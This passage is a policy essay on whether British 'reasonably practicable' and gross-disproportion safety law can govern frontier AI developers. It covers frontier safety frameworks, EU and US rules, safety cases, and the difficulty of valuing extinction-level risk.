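Some workplace law already applies the test to AI. Minutes of HSE's January 2026 board meeting record that British law requires employers to identify and manage workplace risks, including those from AI. New South Wales went further in February 2026 with an Act on digital work systems, which include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. SafeWork NSW, the state's workplace regulator, says businesses must ensure "so far as is reasonably practicable" that such systems do not put workers at risk. The new Act amends an older one, which defines that phrase partly by whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The new Act's main duties are not yet in force.

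These laws mostly concern businesses that use AI and the people who work for them. A British AI developer's duty to the wider public is less clear. ONR counts any reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm, even if the harm has never happened. A developer that plans for a catastrophe in its own safety policy would struggle to call it unforeseeable, but could still dispute how probable it is and whether people abroad count.

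By August 2026, according to ARI (2026), a policy group, three American states had laws on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which frontier AI developers explain how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A law that only holds a developer to its own framework imposes no disproportion factor unless the developer has chosen one.

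Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. American aviation instead sets a probability limit, allowing failures that would prevent continued safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Many AI developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. Total risk can then keep rising while each new model seems to add little.

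Ziosi and colleagues found only limited use of cost-benefit reasoning. Meta's 2025 framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and under its own framework Anthropic weighs risks and benefits when it sets deployment standards. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits frontier AI, because the uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. Those are good reasons not to rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, and British regulators don't allow that either.

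The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses how regulators can manage those risks without holding back innovation. The paper uses "proportionality" to mean a general balance between these two aims, with no fixed multiple of cost to benefit.

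Developers want a larger part in writing the rules. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour standards based on fast-changing industry practice, developed alongside government oversight. British safety law also starts from good practice, but the regulator decides what counts as good, subject to the courts. Who decides matters because there is no accepted limit on AI risk to check the standards against. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of a limit lets developers apply safety-engineering terms to thresholds that nobody can verify.

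Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) want to apply the British test to frontier AI through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They want developers to start building the argument when training begins, instead of waiting until just before release. They also note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing extinction or total disempowerment, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They respond by invoking the ALARP principle, which allows a developer to deploy a system once further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate.

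The disproportion test can limit the safeguards a developer must adopt only if the catastrophe has a finite value, such as the £18.8 quadrillion that HSE's figure gives for everyone now alive. If the loss is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability at all has an infinite benefit, and no cost is disproportionate to it. A developer could then never finish the safety case while another safeguard was possible.
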